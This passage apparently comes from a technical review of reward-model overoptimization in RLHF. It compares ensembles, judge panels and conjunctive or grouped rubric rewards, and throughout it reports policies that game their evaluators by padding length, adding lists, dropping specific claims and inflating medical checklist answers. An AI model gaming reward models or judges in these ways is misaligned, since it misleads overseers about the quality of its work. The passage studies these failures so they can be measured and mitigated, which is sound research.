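- **XSum/NLI:** writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source. Here the reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data, where the largest ones picked the preferred TL;DR summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed more when one of them chose the best of 64 summaries. The average score from that model rose from 0.67 to 2.88, but models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when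 a differently pretrained model did the scoring. An ensemble can remove this kind of error. The rest of the gain may be real improvement or error the models share, and this comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

The researchers used two evaluators to judge the final responses. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. It compared pairs of responses in both orders to cancel any bias towards the response shown first.

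### The minimum against the mean

Taking the minimum requires reward models with a common zero point, so the researchers trained them with the extra term described earlier, which is 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores in each preference pair. If a model scores a pair 12 and 10, the penalty is 0.01 × 22², or 4.84. Scores of 1 and −1 predict the same preference but incur no penalty.

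Each ensemble had five members, and the table covers the ensembles whose members had different pretraining. It shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. The researchers drew 64 responses per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and reward-model size | Mean | Median | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
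| TL;DR, 220 million | 72.1% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 79.2% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

Every rule beat a single model. The mean did best in five of the six rows, and the minimum did worst in five. Eisenstein and colleagues call the differences between rules small and the minimum inferior overall. The differences are small in absolute terms, but not relative to the benefit of using an ensemble. In the bottom row, the mean gained 3.7 points over a single model and the minimum gained 1.3, about a third as much.

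The exception is TL;DR with the smallest reward models, where both conservative rules did slightly better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there. The minimum also had the highest average T5-XXL reward in two of the three TL;DR ensembles that shared pretraining, though the margins were tiny.

The minimum beats a single proxy but loses to the mean, roughly as the calculation for normal errors predicts. In theory, the minimum's main advantage is against rare, extreme overestimates, and a sample of 64 responses contains few of those. The table therefore doesn't rule out an advantage under much heavier selection.

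PPO applies more pressure, but the researchers report no PPO results for the minimum. The nearest substitute is the mean minus one standard deviation. The next table gives the average T5-XXL reward on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models, as the KL penalty gets weaker:

| KL weight | Single model | Mean, same pretraining | Mean, different pretraining | Mean minus one standard deviation, different pretraining |
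|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The single model overoptimized badly, and the diverse ensemble did so much less. But at the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean gave a worse result than using the mean alone. The subtraction helped when the members shared pretraining (0.24 against 0.04) and made almost no difference with the largest, differently pretrained reward models (2.69 against 2.65). On this evidence, I would not expect a conservative rule to help reliably.

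### What different pretraining adds

Which models were in the ensemble mattered at least as much as how their rewards were combined. With the largest reward models on TL;DR, the mean of five differently pretrained models won 90.0% of comparisons, the mean of five that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and a single model won 85.3%. Varying the pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's gain over a single model. The effect was smaller on Helpfulness, where the corresponding win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

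PaLM 2's judgments, made only for the largest reward models, were broadly consistent with these results. Under best-of-n, single reward models were significantly worse than ensembles on both preference tasks. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining had a significant advantage on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for an ensemble, but they can start from different public models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models and found consistent differences between the values that Llama-based and Gemma-based models reward. The researchers traced these differences to the base models. They found them again in reward models they trained themselves while controlling for the source and amount of preference data, so fine-tuning on the same preferences doesn't remove them. This supports mixing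 base models only indirectly, because reward models with different values may still make the same errors.

### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked simple features of the responses that policies wrote after PPO. They compared policies trained on the mean of a diverse ensemble with policies trained on each member alone, using reward models of 770 million parameters.

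On Helpfulness, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human preference data. On TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch they shared with the original post. Training had amplified annotators' slight preference for longer summaries and more copying. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer ways to be wrong, so it can score well for factuality while being less useful.

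If all the reward models in an ensemble share an error and reward an exploit equally, no rule based on their scores can detect it. Converting the scores to probabilities and multiplying them doesn't help either, because the exploit raises every factor.

All the ensemble members shifted in the same direction for length on TL;DR and missing numbers on XSum/NLI, but the list example is less clear-cut. The share of lists reached about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. A minimum might therefore have discouraged lists more than the mean did, but the researchers used only the mean in this analysis.

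Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases, which is useful. But optimization can move a policy to responses unlike anything in the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. On XSum/NLI, ensembles gave only small improvements, and different pretraining made little difference. The researchers guess that short summaries were such an easy strategy that every reward model led to them.

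### Why the gold-model results looked better

Coste and colleagues nearly eliminated overoptimization by combining conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues still found it when they used ensembles. One reason for the difference is that Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to label preferences, and the errors in those labels were random, so they couldn't give the proxy reward models a consistent bias.

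Biased labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The reward models came to favour lists even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so cleaner labels might not have prevented this.

Measured overoptimization also depends on the evaluator. Under PPO, evaluations by PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than those by T5-XXL, and the win rates PaLM 2 gave fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. A gold-model experiment has no outside evaluator to reveal this problem.

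Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for longer, which gives a policy more time to find exploits. They trained a separate policy for each KL weight for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, while the main PPO runs in the gold-model study lasted 3,000 steps.

Ensembles beat single reward models in both studies. The results for conservative rules differ, but this difference is harder to interpret because the experimental setups also differed. The gold-model study used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses and subtracted a multiple of the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 responses and subtracted the standard deviation.

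### Do newer evaluators still share errors?

T5 is an old model, and developers now often replace trained reward models with language-model judges, which are general models prompted to assess responses. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that judges from different companies still share many mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

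*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On a second dataset, the best single judge scored 84.2% and the majority vote 77.7%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods used the correct answers.

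Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on preference pairs, which is closer to how reward models work. Their main panel used five small open-weight models with two prompts each. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of the pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Pairs of these three judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

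The formula that converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent evaluators gives:

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten open-weight (five models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
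| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open-weight | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Trained reward models look no better. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, with average error correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, so mixing strong and weak judges added the most independent information. But mixing them didn't always improve the verdict. On RewardBench, the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5% by majority vote, while the three frontier judges from different providers reached 93.3%. Taking the minimum over the mixed panel would be riskier still, since a mistaken low score from one weak judge could be enough to reject a good response.

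Wrong reference labels may somewhat inflate the frontier correlations, because every judge that gets a mislabeled pair right is counted as wrong. If 3% of labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.33 instead of zero. Hossain and colleagues found that extra label noise barely changed the correlation for the open-weight panel, but those judges make far more errors of their own. Label mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.56, but they could explain part of it.

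Reward models share some biases but not others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty. An ensemble of these models would still reward overconfidence under any of the usual rules for combining scores.

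Length bias, however, differed between the reward models. The older DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while several newer models penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Suppose wordiness adds 1 to one model's score and subtracts 1 from another's, and terseness does the reverse. Length then cancels out of the mean, while the minimum penalizes both extremes and pushes the policy towards medium-length answers.

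### Exploits under optimization

These correlations come from fixed sets of questions or responses. Training pushes a policy toward responses that its evaluator overrates, and other evaluators may or may not overrate them too.

Reward models sometimes share errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained against a small Qwen judge learned to produce responses that two larger judges from another developer also overrated.

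Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics, each against a single judge without access to the correct answers. Within a family, larger judges accepted wrong answers less often, but judges of similar size from different families differed greatly. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 89%. Because each policy was trained against only one judge, these figures don't show whether the other two would have accepted the same answers. A minimum over all three would be at least as hard to satisfy as the strictest judge alone, and harder still the less their mistakes overlap.

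In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, with a single model checking each criterion. Three stronger models from different families then rechecked the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker on medical questions, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Taking the minimum of GPT-4o-mini's score and that of any one of the three would have withheld that credit. But the policy had never trained against those three models, so it had no opportunity to learn what would fool them.

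Using the same rubric also gives judges a shared error. Even with a stronger checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Taking the minimum over any number of judges using the same rubric would not have detected this.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen model against evaluators from several model families at once. The model solved school mathematics problems, and four evaluators (the model itself plus Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models) each gave a probability that the answer was correct. The reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, which is the logarithm of their geometric mean, so the experiment directly tests multiplying an ensemble's scores.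 A single low probability reduces the reward fairly sharply. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.31.

In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, using several evaluators didn't prevent overoptimization. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly even when the answer was wrong. Taking the strict minimum might have delayed the collapse, because a high reward would have required a high rating from every evaluator, but they didn't try it.

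Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw correct answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1%.

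## Training experiments in which several qualities are all required

Two studies trained models on scores for different qualities that are all required, combining the same scores once with a sum and once with a conjunctive rule. They test this case more directly than the ensemble experiments, which don't show how a product performs in it. Wang and colleagues combined a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combined the items on medical checklists.

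### Deriving a product from the goal

Wang and colleagues start from what the trained policy should look like. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good, and let π₀ be the starting policy. Sampling from π₀ and keeping only the good responses gives each response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × P(G = 1 | x, y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/λ makes the preference for good responses stronger or weaker. Reinforcement learning with a reward u and a KL penalty of weight λ has a known ideal solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to

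π₀(y | x) × exp(u(x, y)/λ).

The two expressions match when u is the log probability that the response is good. If "good" means preferred to the reference response, this probability is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be log σ(r − r_ref).

With several qualities, the goal is a response that is good on all of them, and the reward becomes

log P(G₁ = 1 and … and G_k = 1) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(r_k − r_k,ref).

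This equality relies on the independence assumption described earlier, which applies only for a fixed prompt and response. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across responses. For example, refusals are often harmless but unhelpful, and the two rewards were negatively correlated across responses from Wang and colleagues' starting policy.

In the earlier example, with success probabilities of (0.9, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.99), the summed raw scores tie because each response's odds of success multiply to 81. Training on that sum therefore leaves the ratio of the model's probabilities of producing the two responses unchanged. With λ = 1, the transformed reward multiplies this ratio by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, in favour of the balanced response. A weaker KL penalty makes the shift much larger. At λ = 0.1, about the heaviest penalty in the experiments with this rule, that factor is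 raised to the tenth power, which makes it nearly 400.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

The researchers trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on Anthropic's human preference data, one for each quality. They used these reward models to select responses from a small PaLM 2 model by best-of-n, with n up to 191. They also used them to train the PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL weights. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities.

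The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings and reported the best, which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.5 under best-of-n and 0.6 under PPO. The transformed rule has no weights, but its reference scores play a similar role, since lowering the reference for one quality makes it easier to satisfy and shifts optimization toward the other. Wang and colleagues used the starting policy's median score as the reference for both qualities under best-of-n, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile under PPO. They did not search for the best references, so the baseline probably had at least as much tuning.

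The transformed rule had a higher win rate than the weighted sum under best-of-n and at every KL distance under PPO. The gap was moderate when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point. Further away, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap became much larger. The weighted sum also produced more responses with one score far above the other.

Adding raw scores made overoptimization worse than training on a single quality did. The policy reached extremely high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. It then exploited the helpfulness reward model more to keep the helpfulness score high.

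The win criterion somewhat favors the transformed rule, because under best-of-n the rule estimates the probability that a response beats the median on both qualities, and the evaluation counts how often this happens. A weighted sum has a different aim, and someone who would accept a slightly less harmless answer for a much more helpful one might prefer its choices. T5-XXL was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

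### Saturation and conjunction

The log-sigmoid changes the reward in two ways, either of which could explain the better results. It saturates, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward. It also makes the sum of several transformed scores act as a conjunction, because a high score on one quality can't make up for a very low score on another.

Saturation matters even with one quality. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw scores and λ = 1, training multiplies the probability of generating the second response, relative to the first, by 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. Few reward models can reliably distinguish two responses this good, so the larger shift mostly amplifies noise.

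Wang and colleagues also trained policies on helpfulness alone and on harmlessness alone, so there were no separate rewards to combine. The transformed reward beat the raw one at every KL distance in evaluations with both T5-XXL and a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two known exploits, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

The best-of-n results are the clearest evidence that conjunction helps. Transforming a single reward can't change which response best-of-n picks, so the improvement on two qualities must come from how the transformed scores trade off against each other. The gain under PPO at low KL distances also suggests that conjunction helps, since the policy had not yet moved far enough to exploit the rewards much. At high KL distances, conjunction and reduced exploitation probably both contribute, but the experiment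 can't show how much each does.

The ablation doesn't separate them either, because it covered only helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference did worse than the raw reward, because each prompt's arbitrary zero then determines where saturation begins.

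Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid with a single reward on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After one pass through the training prompts with PPO, they measured how often each policy beat the starting model on a standard set of instructions, with a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
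| log σ(score − reference) | 47.6% |
| σ(score − reference) | 70.8% |

With the log-sigmoid, the win rate still fell during training, but it did not collapse almost completely as it did with the raw score. The plain sigmoid, which is bounded on both sides, did better than the log-sigmoid, which can become hugely negative for a bad response. Saturation can therefore be very valuable even when the reward does not require several qualities at once. Some of this benefit is specific to PPO, where extreme rewards destabilize the network that predicts the reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no such network.

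Neither group of researchers tried adding the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would be a useful control for Wang and colleagues' experiment. The sum of probabilities also saturates, but it lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another much more than the product does. The sum is the same for (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), while the products are about 0.01 and 0.25. If adding probabilities worked as well at high KL distances, saturation would explain most of the gain there.

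### A checklist that rewards the wrong answers

Medical answers are a harder test because a checklist may have 30 items, of which only a few may matter much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language-model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A policy can therefore miss the critical decision and make up the lost points with easy items, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers call this problem compensation.

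They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO for 300 steps and no KL penalty, then scored them in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the share of points earned on each conversation's detailed checklist, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One example is whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

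Training on the sum overoptimized the 4-billion-parameter model, raising its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," its 10,890-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria. When two judges from different model families compared pairs of medical answers without a checklist, the untrained model won 66% of decided comparisons under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% under GPT-5.6-luna.

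DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced the coverage and appropriateness scores. It agreed with physicians' labels nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), but it did clearly worse on criteria about complex responses.

### Paying for complete groups

The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its combined weight only if all its criteria hold:

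reward = Σₖ Wₖ × (product of the criteria in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ,

where each criterion is 1 or 0 and Wₖ is the total weight of group k. If criteria hold independently with probabilities pⱼ, the gain in expected reward from making criterion i more likely is

(Wₖ / total weight) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria in its group.

Suppose a checklist has 20 equally weighted criteria in groups of four, and the criteria in one group have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being met. A summed reward rises at a rate of 0.05 as any of these probabilities increases. The grouped reward, which multiplies the probabilities within each group, rises at a rate of 0.146 for the hard criterion and 0.016 for each easy one. But if all four probabilities were 0.1, the rate would be only 0.0002 for each criterion, which is the sparsity problem of all-or-nothing rewards.

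ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For a training prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups covering emergency recognition, possible causes, the expected examination and clear communication. The emergency group gets no credit if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

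Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts to see what each reward paid for. "Grouped, original wording" means the same groups without the rewriting or the failure clauses. Changes are in points out of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
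| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing changes the reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Summing the criteria gives a large reward for naming items, and grouping the criteria removes that reward. The penalty for an unnecessary test comes mostly from the failure clauses, because none of the original criteria prohibited unnecessary tests.

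Grouping did not, however, increase the penalty for omitting the key advice. Deleting it lowered the score by 0.8 points, about the same as under the sum. This is probably because many groups were already failing in the untrained model's answers, so deleting the advice could not lower their scores further. Grouping gives a critical item extra protection only once the model can satisfy the rest of the group.

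### What changes the result, and what does not

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on variants of the reward, with three random seeds each. The last column compares each result with the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | – |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 0% |
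| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| One holistic score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38% |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 30% |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 37% |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 39% |
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 4% |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | −2% |

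Changing how the criteria were combined helped, even though their wording stayed the same. Cutting the answers' length by 42% barely helped, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, which suggests that a better-weighted sum would not have been enough.

The case for a strict conjunction is weaker. For the holistic score, the judge read the original checklist and marked the whole answer from 1 to 10. This method uses no product and does not require every criterion to hold, yet it recovered as much as ProRubric. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the holistic score reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the sum 29.5. Giving partial credit within each group also made little difference. The researchers therefore do not claim that hard conjunction is the better operator. The successful variants all avoid scoring each criterion separately and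 adding the results.

The value of rewriting the criteria is also uncertain in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's group descriptions and then judged the final answers, so it may have scored answers trained on its own wording too highly. When GPT-5.6-luna judged the answers, the grouped original criteria scored 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3, compared with 14.4 for the sum. Grouping beat the sum under both judges, but rewriting the criteria improved the score only under DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

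Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar reversal on rubrics that omit important failures. A further test partly supports this explanation. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness under the sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping achieved. It also raised ProRubric to 43.1 and the holistic score to 44.1. The added criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, so this test favors a better checklist. Still, the gains from grouping and from the added criterion add up, and a developer can make both changes.

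### How a KL penalty changes the comparison

The main runs had no KL penalty, which is a severe test of any reward. Adding one gave the following results for appropriateness and coverage:

| KL weight | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0, 32.1 | 36.8, 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8, 28.8 | 36.9, 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9, 27.7 | 48.0, 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3, 28.4 | 53.6, 28.4 |

With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, ProRubric kept almost half of its gain in coverage and came within about six points of the untrained model's appropriateness. The sum needed a weight four times as large to reach similar appropriateness, and at that weight the model had learned less. Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles likewise worked best with a weak KL penalty.

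Without the penalty, ProRubric mostly delays the damage rather than preventing it. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3.

### Compensation between groups

ProRubric still falls short of the untrained model, partly because it adds up the groups' scores. In the car-accident example, emergency recognition carries 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it completely can still earn 75% of the total reward from the other three groups. The policy also kept adding material, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

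Putting everything in one group removes this compensation, but it did not improve appropriateness, and coverage was lower. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of eight responses, all eight then received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets. The researchers did not test making only the emergency group mandatory, which would be a natural compromise.

Outside medicine, the benefit depends on what the checklist asks for. The researchers judged answers in four fields on the same four general questions, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first. Compared with the untrained model, appropriateness changed as follows:

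| Field | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, naming an item rarely earned points because the criteria required derivations. Grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria did matter. On a test of literature questions, where the goal is to list many findings, ProRubric scored slightly below the sum (61.1 against 62.9).

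Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of such a checklist. Fine-tuning the same 4-billion-parameter model to imitate high-scoring answers from a public dataset raised its appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Fine-tuning did worse on some tests outside medicine, including a 12-point drop on difficult science questions for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### A noisy criterion inside a conjunction

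Neither study deliberately made one component noisier than the others, but the risk from judge errors can be calculated. Suppose a group requires all eight of its criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion 3% of the time, independently. A perfect answer then passes the group 78% of the time. With a 7% error rate, it passes only 56% of the time. If all 32 criteria were required, a perfect answer would pass just 38% of the time, even with a 3% error rate. If the criteria were summed instead, a perfect answer would lose on average only 3% of its points at the lower error rate and 7% at the higher one.

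A single unreliably judged criterion does similar damage. If the judge fails a perfect answer on one criterion 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes, the answer loses 30% of the group's credit on average, eight times as much as it would if the criteria were summed.

Wrong acceptances are less of a problem when every criterion must be met. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that accepted 10.4% of missing elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. If its errors were independent, an answer missing two required elements would pass an all-or-nothing group about 1% of the time, while a sum would give it, on average, about a tenth of the credit for both. But errors tend to cluster. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of that judge's 85 errors, so a developer should check the judge's accuracy on each criterion before making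 it mandatory.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how well a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge distinguished satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones. On average, the judge's pass rate was 71 percentage points higher for responses that met a criterion than for those that didn't, but the standard deviation of this gap was about 37 points. Some of this spread may be sampling error, because they measured the gap within groups of responses, but the judge probably passed or failed responses almost at random on some criteria.

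With the judge's raw scores, rescaling to give every criterion equal influence reduced the share of response groups that the sum ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in the criteria that the judge assesses least accurately. Capping each criterion's contribution worked better.

Training experiments also suggest that strict rules are fragile. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should depend on the facts being right. They compared a flat sum with a hard gate, which removes the dependent credit when the prerequisite fails, and a soft gate, which multiplies it by

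q + (1 − q)λ,

where q is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and λ is now the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Suppose a prerequisite really holds but a noisy judge gives it only 0.45. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 reduces the dependent credit to zero. A soft gate with λ = 0.2 keeps 56% of it.

| Policy | Flat sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
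| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

These are average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The hard gate did worse than the sum on all three with both models, which Lv and colleagues attribute to noisy judgments. When people had labelled the prerequisite as satisfied, the soft gate preserved 65% of the dependent credit and the hard gate only 23%. With soft gates, no single low judgment could erase all the credit, and multiplying them worked well. For criteria with several prerequisites, the product scored 72.6, compared with 70.5 for the geometric mean and 69.4 for the ordinary mean.

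Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, likewise found that strict rules lost to a sum. They trained three Qwen models on general and scientific checklists and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Model | Minimum | Veto by hard rules | Equal-weight sum | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.6 | 40.2 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 54.0 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
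| Qwen3, 30 billion | 61.3 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 67.9 |

Focal Reward is a weighted sum that shifts weight towards criteria the model's best responses still fail. Before normalization, a criterion that is 50% satisfied gets about 25 times the weight of one that is 90% satisfied. Like a product, this gives the model more incentive to improve where it is weak, but a failing verdict on one criterion can't cancel the reward from the others.

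These benchmarks don't measure whether an answer buries its most important point, so they could miss the harm that ProRubric reduces. That can't be the whole explanation, because ProRubric also improved coverage. Its small groups may have been more forgiving than a minimum over the whole checklist. Its judge may also have been more lenient, since it gave one verdict on each group instead of separate verdicts to be multiplied. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of wrong credit, at 33% of cases, was crediting a criterion when one of its required parts was missing. ProRubric's written conjunction may therefore behave more like a soft gate than its formula suggests.

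### Correlated judgments

Wang and colleagues did not test their independence assumption. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of being judged good on each of two qualities, and annotators always give its two qualities the same verdict. It is good on both 50% of the time, but the product is 25%. A second response with chances of 90% and 45% has a product of about 41%, so multiplying ranks it higher, even though it can be good on both at most 45% of the time.

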